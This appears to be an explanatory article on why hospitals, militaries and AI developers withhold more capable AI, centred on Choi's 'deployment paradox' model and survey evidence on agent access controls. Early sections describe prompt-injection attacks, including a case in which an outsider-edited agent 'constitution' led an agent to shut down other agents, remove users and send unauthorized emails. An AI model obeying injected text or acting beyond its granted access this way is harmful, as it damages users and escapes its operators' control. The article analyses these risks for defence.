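# When organizations rationally withhold more capable AI, and what that does to safety incentives

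## What it means to withhold a more capable system

Some organizations hold back an AI system more capable than their current one because a breach would harm them more than the system would benefit them. A firm withholds a system when it declines to install a product it could buy, an armed force when it keeps a new system off the battlefield, and an AI developer when it finishes a model but does not release it. The choice can be sound for the organization and still matter a great deal to outsiders, because it affects how much anyone spends on security and who uses the technology.

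In a hypothetical example, a hospital could give an AI agent access to all its patient records. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out using software tools, with little human supervision. The agent could assemble a patient's history before an appointment, draft referrals, chase unpaid bills and notice two prescriptions that should not be combined. After considering what an attacker could do with the same access, the managers decide against it and keep a narrower tool that searches the medical literature but does not access patient records.

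Their main worry is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Anyone who can insert a sentence into that material, such as a referral letter or a web page, can therefore try to give the agent orders. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the hospital version, in which an outsider takes over an agent working under a physician's supervision and has it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) regards the weakness as structural, something no vendor can simply patch, and recounts an experiment by Shapira and colleagues. An outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and store it in an online document that the outsider could still edit. The outsider later added "holidays", each with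 prescribed behaviour, and the agent set about shutting down other agents, removing users from a chat server and sending unauthorized emails.

Defences reduce the success of such attacks but do not eliminate them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) collected AI developers' own test results for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, and found that the attacks' success rate was falling but still relatively high. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a paper on medical systems in which several agents work on a case together, reports that warnings in the prompt lower the success rate in medical tests but do not stop the attacks. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), on agents in health care, concludes that the controls belong in the software around the model, because the model cannot be relied on to recognize injected text.

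The standard control of that kind is least-privilege access, which gives each system only the data and powers its task requires. An agent that books appointments can see the calendar but not the psychiatric notes. Sean Kelly, a physician and executive at the security company Imprivata, told Bettelheim that an agent's credentials should also expire after a set time. Maiti describes a design for nine agents at a health technology company in which each agent can contact only a short list of outside addresses, and a separate program holds the passwords so that the agent never has them. If an attacker uses prompt injection to trick an agent into sending patient data to an address not on the list, the connection fails and the data is not stolen.

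*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses "authority exposure" to mean the data access, workflow reach and power to act that come with a deployed system. An organization can in principle have a very capable agent with little authority exposure, but separating the two takes work that many have not done. Maiti's own audit found twelve access keys in one agent's settings file. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, which Choi cites, 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. An organization that has not done this work is left to choose between giving an agent broad access and giving it none.

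Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, came close to the imagined case. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, its chief information officer, Denise Zabawski, says the hospital has been slow to deploy Copilot and ChatGPT connectors, which link those assistants to an organization's files, while it finishes security work on its file shares. The hospital is delaying deployment rather than refusing it, and most withholding is probably partial in this way.

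### Who holds back, and who bears the loss

Breach exposure is what an organization stands to lose if someone compromises, steals, captures or copies a system. It differs a good deal between an adopter, a military and a developer.

The hospital is an adopter that chooses not to deploy a system it could buy. If it deployed the system and suffered a breach, it would pay for the investigation, patient notices, lawsuits and fines. Patients would also suffer a loss, and a diagnosis that has become public cannot be made private again. By holding back, the hospital forgoes the labor the agent would have saved, and the vendor loses a sale.

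A military that withholds a system already owns it. It fears that the enemy will capture a working example, then copy it or find a countermeasure. This fear kept several weapons out of use for part of the Second World War. Most of the harm from capture would fall on the military's own side, on the troops and civilians who later face the copy. Most of the harm from withholding the system also falls on its own side, because other troops fight without it in the meantime. Unlike a hospital, a defence ministry therefore has reason to count most of the harm from either choice, though it can still leave out harm to third countries.

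A developer withholds a model when it has built and paid for the model but does not release it. Bengio and colleagues describe degrees of release, from models the public cannot reach at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to open-weight models. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model without the developer's control. Users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some developers choose a staged release, giving the model to selected users first and larger groups later. A developer that withholds a model gives up revenue. If it releases the model and someone uses it for a cyberattack, the victims bear most of the damage, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks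 they create.

These decisions also differ in how easily the organization can reverse them. A hospital can switch an agent off, but it cannot retrieve records that have already leaked. A developer can close access to a model that runs on its own servers. Nobody can take back published weights or a captured weapon, which makes waiting more valuable in those cases. A developer that withholds a model from release may still use it heavily inside the company.

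### Takeover and copying

Breach exposure takes two forms, and they call for different precautions.

In a takeover, an attacker gains control of a system and uses its access to do damage. The damage depends much more on that access than on how capable the system is. Access can lead to harm even without an attacker. Bettelheim reports that in 2024 an automated note-taker joined an online meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old recurring invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the list, some of whom no longer worked there. This was an ordinary transcription tool that needed only a place on the invitation and permission to send email. Least-privilege access is the natural remedy, since it limits what a system can affect if it is hijacked or makes a mistake.

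Copying occurs when someone else obtains the capability itself, by theft, capture or imitation, and the owner loses its advantage. The damage depends on how far ahead the owner was and on what the new holder does with the system. Limiting the system's access to the owner's records does not help once a rival has its own copy. For AI developers, the obvious target is the weights, which are computer files. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. However, they judged that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some of the needed protections, such as securing hardware supply chains, would take years. A thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that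 now push developers towards caution.

A hospital that rents its AI has almost no reason to fear copying, because the secret belongs to the vendor. Its problem is takeover. A military can face both risks, and keeping a system out of the field prevents the enemy from capturing it there. Non-release protects a developer less well. It keeps outsiders from using the model and rivals from training their own models on its answers (distillation). But the weights remain on the developer's servers, where a thief can look for them whether or not the public has access, so a developer that cites theft as its reason for not releasing a model has dealt with only part of the danger.

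### Rational for whom?

In economics, an organization is rational if it picks the option with the highest expected payoff to itself, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Calling a choice rational in this sense doesn't imply approval of it. Some invented figures show how much the organization's interest can differ from everyone else's.

Suppose the records agent would save the hospital $1.5 million a year, and a breach through it would cost the hospital $9.77 million. That was the average cost of a health care breach in IBM's data for 2024, which Choi uses, compared with $4.88 million across all industries. If the chance of such a breach is 20% a year, the expected loss is about $1.95 million, and the hospital does better to withhold the agent. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is about $0.98 million, and the hospital does better to deploy it.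 But if a breach would also do $10 million of harm to patients that the hospital never pays for, the expected loss to everyone at 10% is about $1.98 million, which is more than the agent saves. The hospital still deploys the agent because its own expected loss is unchanged.

Harm that falls on outsiders is an externality, and the decision maker leaves it out of the calculation. Choi points to the customers, business partners and critical infrastructure that a compromised agent could reach. The decision maker may also leave out benefits to others. If the hospital earns nothing from preventing illnesses, it may withhold an agent that would prevent them, even though its patients would be better off with it. An organization's rational choice can therefore be too cautious for society when it withholds a system, or too bold when it deploys one.

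The calculation above also treats a small chance of a very large loss as equal to a guaranteed loss of the same average size. A hospital that one breach could bankrupt would hold back sooner. In Choi's model, a better AI system can lead even a risk-neutral firm to deploy less AI, a result called the deployment paradox.

### Activity and care

Organizations can lower a risk by doing less of the risky thing or by doing it more carefully. Steven Shavell distinguished the two in his work on accident law, beginning with *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his usual example, whether and how often someone drives is the activity level, and how fast they drive is a matter of care. Withholding an AI system lowers the activity level, which here is the number of departments that use an agent. Care is the monitoring and access control around each use.

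Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts this into a short formula. Let z be the number of times someone engages in the activity and b(z) the benefit from it. Each time, the person spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when it maximizes

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

The best level of care is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The activity should then expand until the benefit of one more trip equals that minimum.

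An injurer who must pay for all the harm they cause chooses the right amount of both care and activity. Under a negligence rule, where only the careless pay, drivers take proper care but drive too much, because they don't pay for accidents that happen despite that care. The same logic suggests that a hospital that avoids liability by meeting every security standard will deploy its AI agents too widely.

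### Two questions about restraint

In Shavell's formula, the best level of care per trip does not depend on the number of trips, so someone who drives half as much spends half as much on care in total but is just as careful each time. If AI systems worked like this, withholding would shrink the total security budget without changing the standard of protection. But withholding could also raise or lower that standard. An organization that has shelved a system earns nothing from it and may see little point in building the controls that would make it safe. The prospect of earning money from the system is also a reason to build those controls, and Nationwide Children's was doing its security work while the connectors were on hold.

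Restraint may reduce risky use or only displace it. Displacement happens when one source holds back and use or development shifts to another system or actor. It matters most when the new source is a less governed actor, one with weaker safeguards, monitoring or legal duties. But use can also shift to a system that the organization has more control over. City of Hope, a health system in California, stopped using a commercial AI tool for clinical documentation over security and privacy concerns and built its own, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

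Staff may keep using a tool that their organization has blocked, which is easy to imagine at Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming. It blocked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that the chief information officer then faced objections. About 952,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and blocking it on a hospital's network does not stop physicians from using it on their own phones. In the Imprivata survey of 250 health security and AI officials that Bettelheim cites, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being adopted without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells security products and benefits from an alarming figure. The survey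 also does not show that bans caused the unapproved use, since staff may bring in tools that nobody has forbidden.

For developers, the relevant concept is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another does little to reduce risk. They caution against using this argument too freely, because a long series of releases that each add a little risk can still raise the overall risk substantially.

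## A model of a firm that deploys less as AI gets better

A hospital usually decides how many departments will use an AI agent and how much to spend on protecting it, and it revisits both decisions when a better product comes out. Sukwoong Choi's model, published in April 2026, describes a firm making these decisions. Choi uses it to derive the deployment paradox, in which a better system leads the firm to use less AI even though the firm weighs every cost and benefit correctly.

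### The firm's profit

The firm chooses deployment α (alpha) and defence d to maximize its profit π:

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d

Deployment is an index of how intensively the firm uses AI. It isn't a percentage and can exceed 1. For a hospital, it might reflect how many departments use an agent and how much work they hand to it. Defence is what the firm spends on security for its AI systems, such as monitoring and incident response.

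The firm takes the other three quantities as given. θ (theta) is the capability of the AI system. μ (mu) is the firm's readiness to use AI, which grows when it redesigns its workflows or trains its staff. λ (lambda) is breach-loss magnitude, the severity of the loss once a breach has happened. Choi treats λ as fixed because it depends on how the firm has built its network over many years. A firm can hire more security analysts this quarter, but it takes much longer to divide a network into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest.

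The first term of the formula, (θ + μ)α, is the benefit of using AI. Each unit of deployment is worth more when the system is more capable or the firm is better prepared. The second term, α²/2, is the cost of fitting AI into the organization. It grows faster than deployment because the tenth department is harder to coordinate than the first.

The third term is the expected loss from a breach, which is the chance of a breach times the damage. The chance is α/(α + d), where d is the firm's spending on defence, so it is one half if d equals α. Economists call this a Tullock contest function, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to describe rivals spending to win a prize. Here the firm's defences compete with the openings that deployment gives attackers. The damage is λαθ, so it rises with how widely the firm uses AI (α), how badly it contains breaches (λ) and how capable the system is (θ). The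 last term, d, is the spending on defence itself.

The result depends on θ being in the damage term. Choi argues that capability increases damage indirectly, because the most valuable uses of a capable system require more authority exposure and firms' access controls haven't kept up. An agent that answers questions about billing codes needs only a manual, while one that manages a whole referral needs patient records, the appointment calendar and an email account. Choi leaves readiness out of the damage term on the assumption that training staff and redesigning workflows make AI more useful without giving it more access.

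### How much the firm spends on defence

Suppose the firm has already settled on some level of deployment. One more unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + d)². The firm keeps adding defence until the saving has dropped to the cost:

λα²θ/(α + d)² = 1

α + d = α√(λθ)

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The asterisk marks the best choice. The first unit of defence saves λθ, so if λθ is 1 or less, defence never saves more than it costs and the firm spends nothing on it.

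Putting d* back into α/(α + d) gives the breach probability when λθ exceeds 1:

p* = 1/√(λθ)

The breach probability doesn't depend on how much AI the firm deploys, because a firm that deploys twice as much also spends twice as much on defence. Similarly, care per trip in Shavell's formula doesn't depend on the number of trips. But defence spending per unit of deployment rises with capability. When λθ rises from 4 to 9, this spending rises from 1 to 2 and the breach probability falls from one half to one third.

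When λθ is 1 or less, p* equals 1, which means that the firm defends none of the additional exposure that AI creates. It doesn't mean that a breach is certain, because Choi's probability covers only that additional exposure.

In the model, breaches become less likely as AI improves because the firm defends itself better. But each breach does more damage, and preventing breaches costs more.

### Why deployment falls and then rises

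With defence settled, the firm can work out how much AI to deploy. When λθ exceeds 1, the expected loss is p* times λαθ, or α√(λθ), and the defence bill is α√(λθ) − α. Subtracting both from the benefit leaves

π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

This is largest when α equals the expression in square brackets, so

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When λθ is 1 or less, there is no defence bill and the expected loss is simply λαθ. The same steps then give

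α* = μ + θ(1 − λ)

The two formulas agree at λθ = 1 in both value and slope, so deployment doesn't jump when the firm starts paying for defence.

One more unit of capability changes the best level of deployment by 1 − √(λ/θ) under the first formula and by 1 − λ under the second. The 1 is the added benefit of a better system, which is the same at every level of capability. The subtracted term is the added security burden, which includes both breach losses and spending on defence. Once the firm is paying for defence, the total burden rises with the square root of capability, so each further unit adds less to it, because the firm can respond to a larger possible loss by making the loss less likely.

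While θ is below λ, the burden grows faster than the benefit, so deployment falls. Deployment reaches its lowest point, μ + 1 − λ, at θ = λ, where the burden and the benefit grow equally fast, and it rises after that. The firm would deploy about μ if AI had almost no capability, so the total fall is λ − 1.

This also explains why there is no paradox when λ is 1 or less. The slope 1 − λ is then zero or positive. The firm only begins to pay for defence at θ = 1/λ, which is at or beyond the turning point, so the slope never becomes negative afterwards. If λ is μ + 1 or more, the lowest point of the curve is at or below zero and the firm deploys no AI around it, a case Choi sets aside.

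Greater readiness raises deployment at every level of capability but does not move the turning point. A hospital that trains its staff well will use more AI than one that doesn't, but both will stop cutting back at the same level of capability.

Without cyber risk, the firm would deploy θ + μ. The security discount is the gap between this and α*, which equals λθ when λθ is 1 or less and 2√(λθ) − 1 above that. The discount keeps growing with capability even after deployment starts to recover.

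### A hospital's curve

Choi's health care example sets both λ and μ to 2. The table shows how the hospital's figures change as AI improves. The hospital's chosen deployment equals the second column minus the breach loss and the defence spending per unit.

| Capability θ | Deployment without cyber risk | Breach loss per unit deployed | Defence per unit deployed | Chosen deployment α* | Breach probability p* |
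|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.45 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.68 | 0.32 |

When capability rises from 0.5 to 2, each unit of deployment becomes worth 1.5 more to the hospital before integration costs. But expected breach losses rise by 1 per unit, and the hospital now has to spend 1 per unit on defence. On net, each unit is worth 0.5 less, so the hospital cuts deployment from 1.50 to 1.00.

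Between θ = 2 and θ = 5, the benefit grows by 3 per unit and the burden by about 2.3, so deployment recovers to 1.68, which is more than the hospital used with the weakest system. But without cyber risk it would use 7.00, so the security discount has grown from 1.00 to 5.32. A researcher who looked only at rising use would miss how much the hospital was still holding back.

### Keeping the old system

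The hospital in the table adopts whatever system is current and adjusts how widely to use it. In practice, a hospital can often keep the system it has. Choi therefore also compares an old system (θ = 0.5) with a frontier system (θ = 2), one of the most capable on the market.

The firm's profit at its best level of deployment is (α*)²/2, so the firm prefers whichever system it would deploy more widely. For the four industries, Choi takes λ from IBM's 2024 figures on the average cost of a data breach and keeps μ at 2.

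| Industry | Average breach cost, 2024 | λ | Value of old system | Value of frontier system | Upgrades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Health care | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

The financial firm is the more surprising of the two that refuse the frontier system. Its deployment falls until θ = 1.25 and then rises, so at θ = 2 any further improvement would make it deploy more. But deployment hasn't yet recovered fully. The firm would deploy 1.84 of the frontier system, compared with 1.88 of the old one, so it keeps the old one.

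Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which engineers run software they don't fully trust. The firm stays with the old system because its controls cannot contain the new one cheaply enough. Nobody in the firm is making a mistake, and the model includes no switching costs.

The trap can last a long time. When λθ is at least 1 for both systems, Choi shows that upgrading pays only if

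√θF + √θL > 2√λ

where θF is the capability of the frontier system and θL that of the old, or legacy, one. With λ = 2 and an old system at 0.5, the frontier system must exceed θ = 4.5. The hospital's deployment curve turns upward at 2, but the hospital would refuse every upgrade until it could buy a system nine times as capable as its own. The financial firm needs only about 2.17 by the same kind of comparison, so a slightly better product would win it over.

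A hospital could try to escape the trap by buying the frontier model and giving it no more access than the old one had, for instance by using it only to search the medical literature. The basic model doesn't allow this. In it, a higher θ always brings more damage, so the firm is refusing the frontier system together with its access. Choi sketches an extension in which firms can divide AI between high-authority and low-authority uses. As capability rises within the paradox region, firms shift towards low-authority uses and deploy less AI overall, so a hospital there might own the newest model but use it for very little.

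### Does access grow with capability?

Choi tests the link between access and capability by changing the damage term to λαθ^γ. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly authority exposure grows with capability. It is 1 in the basic model, so doubling capability doubles the damage. When λθ^γ exceeds 1, one more unit of capability changes deployment by

1 − γ√λ·θ^(γ/2 − 1)

At γ = 0, access does not depend on capability. The subtracted part disappears, so every improvement in AI raises deployment by the same amount, and the paradox does not occur even for a hospital with very high breach losses.

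Intermediate values of γ matter more because real firms probably fall between the extremes. At γ = 0.5, the hospital's turning point drops from θ = 2 to about 0.63, and the hospital accepts the frontier system. It refuses only if γ is above roughly 0.76. The financial firm refuses only if γ is about 0.98 or higher, so a small drop in γ would reverse its result in the table. The results are just as sensitive to the assumed benefits. If the value of AI grew with the square of capability, the hospital's turning point would move to about 0.79.

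Most of the evidence on access concerns how much access agents have. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the detailed answers to the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites. In that survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need, including 53% who only somewhat agreed. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 228 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January 2026. Its sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for AI agents.

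*Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports similar findings from a later survey by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates. Two thirds of agents relied on broader standing permissions, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. If the figures are right, many firms have agents with more access than they realize. That is awkward for Choi's account, since a firm can't rationally hold back because of an exposure it doesn't recognize.

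Neither survey shows that firms give more access to more capable systems. Some of Baron's findings suggest the opposite. Of the organizations surveyed, 43% ran agents through shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. An agent that uses a nurse's login has the nurse's access, whether the model is weak or strong. That is poor security, but it looks more like a high λ with γ near zero than like Choi's basic model.

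*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that an insurer cannot price an agent's risk from the model alone, since the same model causes different losses for different customers and tasks. One command from a coding agent can delete a production database, but only if the agent has permission to do so, however good its model is.

The argument for a higher γ is that firms widen access as they trust agents with more work. In Baron's survey, 73% expected agents to become very important or critical within a year. Firms will then plausibly give better systems broader powers. Choi acknowledges that no dataset records how the authority firms grant varies with capability, so the paradox rests on an unmeasured assumption.

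Choi also relaxes the assumption that readiness adds nothing to exposure. If readiness adds some, deployment falls over a narrower range of capability. For the hospital, though, the range narrows because it deploys very little AI at all, which is not reassuring. If a unit of readiness adds half as much exposure as a unit of capability, the hospital's deployment falls only up to θ = 1, but it deploys just 0.04 of the old system and 0.10 of the frontier one.

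### What the industry figures mean

Choi divides each industry's average breach cost by the global average of $4.88 million, so an industry with average costs gets λ = 1, the boundary above which the paradox can occur. Nothing in the data puts the boundary there. Setting λ = 1 at health care's breach cost would leave none of the four industries with a paradox, while setting it at retail's would put the other three much further above the boundary, with health care at about 2.8. Choi says the numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate how much AI any industry uses.

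The figures also change quickly. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, lists a global average of $4.99 million, with $6.64 million for health care, $6.29 million for financial services and $5.50 million for industrial firms. Choi's method would now give these sectors a λ of about 1.33, 1.26 and 1.10, respectively. Health care and finance would still refuse the frontier system, and industrial firms would still accept it. But health care's margin for refusing would be much narrower, at 1.68 for the old system against 1.51 for the new. The hospital would now accept a system with θ above about 2.4, compared with 4.5 under the older figures.

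This is hard to reconcile with the meaning of λ, which is meant to reflect controls that take years to build. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the average breach cost in health care fell 10.5% in one year, while in financial services it rose from $5.56 million to $6.29 million. Hospitals are unlikely to have rebuilt their networks that fast. Part of the movement may be due to the sample, which covers 602 breaches in 17 industries. That is about 35 per industry if they were spread evenly, few enough for some unusual cases to shift the average.

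Geography matters more than industry. Underhill puts the average cost of a breach in the United States at $11.5 million. Dividing that by the global average gives the average American organization a λ of 2.3, higher than the 2.00 that Choi assigns to health care worldwide. An American retailer could therefore face a worse loss environment than a hospital elsewhere.

Estimating λ also requires the gain from AI, because λ compares the loss with that gain. A $10 million breach should matter less to a hospital group that saves $50 million a year with AI than to one that saves $1 million. IBM's industry averages cover only the losses, and they leave out losses to outsiders.

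### Attackers, rivals and defensive AI

The attacker in the model does not choose targets or improve its methods. Breaches just become more likely when the firm deploys more or defends less. Choi expects that a more realistic attacker would widen the range over which deployment falls as AI gets better, because a more capable system with more access is a more attractive target.

IBM (2026) reports that AI was involved in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than a year earlier, and that these breaches cost about $1 million more than the global average. Most involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, which can reach a hospital whether or not it uses AI. Withholding an agent does not protect a hospital from a faked phone call, for example, so the rise in these attacks supports the paradox less than it first appears to.

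Attacks on the AI systems themselves are closer to what the model describes. Baker Donelson puts them at 21% of all breaches, up from 13% the year before, though part of the increase may be because more organizations now have AI systems. According to IBM, the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (also 27%). Of the organizations that had an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. These findings fit Choi's view that the danger lies largely in the controls around an AI model. But they come only from organizations that suffered a breach, so they don't show how much safer the others were.

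Attackers also have an advantage that the basic model leaves out, because they need only one of many entry points to work while the firm has to protect them all. Choi accounts for this by changing the breach probability to α^β/(α^β + d), where β is greater than 1. Wider deployment then raises that probability even when the firm defends itself as well as it can. This can strengthen the paradox, but Choi proves this effect only for small changes around a given level of deployment.

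Choi acknowledges that AI could instead lower λ as capability rises, by detecting intrusions or enforcing access rules. Lawrence Gordon, who helped develop the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard cost-benefit framework for security spending that Choi draws on, describes AI as strengthening both attack and defence (Gordon 2025, in *Risk Matters*). Choi's basic model includes neither effect.

Correcting this omission could overturn the result. Suppose λ is proportional to θ^(−k), where k measures how strongly AI capability improves containment. The damage then grows with θ^(1 − k), which has the same effect as lowering γ by k. A k of about 0.25 would be enough to make the hospital in Choi's example accept the frontier system.

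Judging by IBM's data, the benefit could be large. Underhill reports that breaches cost organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security $1.93 million less than those that didn't use them. Subtracting all of that from health care's 2026 average would leave $4.71 million, which is below the global average and would put λ under 1. But this calculation is generous, because some hospitals in the average already use such tools, and organizations that buy them may be better run in other ways. IBM also sells security software. The savings also don't show that a hospital's own clinical agents make it safer, since a hospital can buy AI for its security team and still keep agents away from patient records.

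The firm in the model also has no rivals. Choi notes that competitors adopting the frontier system could push a firm to upgrade when it would otherwise have refused.

### How to test the model

Choi proposes comparing how firms or industries respond when AI improves. A researcher would measure how AI use changes after each gain in capability, and how that change varies with the severity of breach losses. The researcher could use legal liability, breach costs and the number of connected systems an intruder could reach as proxies for λ. The study would also need separate measures of how much authority firms give their systems and how good their controls are, such as the results of access-rights audits.

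Three patterns would support the model. As AI improves, deployment should grow less in industries where potential losses are large than elsewhere, or even shrink. This effect should be weaker in firms with good access controls. Firms with poor controls should keep older systems or confine frontier systems to sandboxes.

Choi writes that higher breach losses should make the response to better AI more negative inside the paradox region and more positive outside it. The formula implies something a little different. The slope, 1 − √(λ/θ), falls as λ rises at every level of capability, so higher losses should lower the response everywhere. Only the slope itself changes sign at θ = λ. This matters for the test because in many ordinary models of cautious firms, high-loss industries would also respond more weakly to better AI. A fall in deployment after AI improved, among high-loss firms with weak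 controls, would be much more distinctive.

Choi says the paradox would not describe high-loss firms with weak controls if they steadily deployed more AI as capability improved, with no fall or levelling off over the predicted range. That range is hard to identify because capability has no natural unit, and nobody knows where θ = λ lies for a real hospital. If hospitals deployed more after each new release, a defender of the model could always reply that AI had already passed the turning point. A fair test would have to fix the range before looking at the data.

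Even a clear fall in hospital use could have another cause. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model without breaches. In the model, doctors earn fees for reviews, such as a radiologist's written report on an X-ray. AI that takes measurements saves the radiologist time without affecting the fee, but AI that can report on the X-ray on its own removes it. Doctors therefore support AI at first, then oppose it if the income they lose exceeds what they save. They use their influence over the public or private insurers that decide what to cover. In one numerical example, adoption rises, falls and then recovers as AI improves.

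Differences in how doctors are paid could help separate the two explanations. Fooken and colleagues point out that doctors in Danish public hospitals receive salaries, so an AI that replaces a reading doesn't directly cost the radiologist a fee. If those hospitals also cut back on AI as it became more capable, lost fees would be a poor explanation and breach losses a better one. Comparing tools within one hospital would help too. An AI that reads normal chest X-rays could replace many paid reports with access to little beyond the images. An agent that assembles patient histories would replace few paid reports but could open every record in the hospital. Under Choi's model, the hospital would hold back the agent, whereas Fooken and colleagues' model implies resistance to the X-ray reader.

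## Evidence that firms and militaries hold back

Choi's test requires a record of how much access firms give their AI systems, and nobody keeps one. The available evidence comes from surveys of managers, official statistics and press reports of particular decisions. An organization illustrates the restraint in Choi's model if it could have used a more capable system but refused it or narrowed its use because of breach exposure. A hospital that has never considered an AI agent, or that finds agents too expensive, isn't holding back in this sense.

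The deployment paradox is harder to demonstrate than general caution, because the evidence must show that improving a system led an organization to deploy it less. A firm that distrusts every agent, weak or strong, is only being cautious and is not evidence of the paradox.

### Surveys of managers

In December 2025 a market research firm working for Apono, which sells access controls, surveyed 250 senior cybersecurity professionals about AI agents. They worked in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at organizations with at least 250 employees. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 98% said security and data concerns had already slowed agent projects, narrowed their scope or led to added reviews.

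The 98% figure covers very different responses. Moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny account for 77 percentage points of it, and significant delays or reduced scope for the other 21. A firm that added one review and then launched its agent unchanged would count towards the 98%. The 21% is a better guide to how many firms held back substantially, though it combines delayed deployments with narrower ones.

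The people Apono surveyed may also be more cautious than their employers. According to Mitchell, executives often promote agents while security teams remain accountable for the cyber risk. A security chief who would be blamed for a breach but get little credit for saved labor may want more restraint than the firm's profits justify. Even so, Apono concludes that organizations want better controls before they expand their use of agents, and are not rejecting them.

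A larger survey suggests that many firms will not wait for those controls. The consulting firm Deloitte polled 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries who were directly involved in their organizations' AI programs. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, with features such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone and a full record of its actions. Yet 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027, so at least 53% expected that level of use but did not yet have mature governance. They may intend to build the controls first, but their plans show little sign of the restraint that Choi's model predicts for firms with poor controls and high potential losses.

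Firms seem to restrict what agents may work on. *Business leaders still don’t trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) describes a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software that connects business applications. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run essential processes from start to finish. Another 43% trusted them only with routine tasks, 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work, and 8% did not trust them with business operations at all. Meanwhile, 86% planned to invest more in agents over the next two years.

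This resembles the extension of Choi's model in which firms shift AI towards low-authority uses. But security was only one reason. While 31% of respondents cited cybersecurity and privacy, 23% cited output quality and 22% said their business processes weren't ready for automation. Agents had also fallen short of expectations on every measure in the survey, including productivity and revenue. Even if there were no attackers, a firm would have good reason to keep an unreliable agent away from its core business.

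In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported that September that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit agents' autonomy. The technology and security professionals interviewed in Tredger's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (2026) thought the attack had changed how companies talk about agents without reducing companies' enthusiasm for them. Both accounts could be true if firms gave agents less authority but kept using them. However, some of Tredger's interviewees work for companies that sell security products, and the interviewees' impressions can't establish how many firms changed course.

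### Official statistics

National statistics offices survey many more firms and have nothing to sell. Their questions are broader, though, and usually concern AI of any kind.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms that do not use AI why they don't. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives the 2025 results for firms that had considered AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives them as shares of all medium and large firms. *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports answers to a similar question from a US survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Firms could choose several reasons.

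| Firms counted | Privacy or security | Lack of expertise or knowledge | Not useful or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU firms that had considered AI | 52.7% | 70.3% | 17.8% |
| All EU firms with 50–249 workers | 8.0% | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| All EU firms with more than 250 workers | 9.3% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months | 22% | 22% | 63% |

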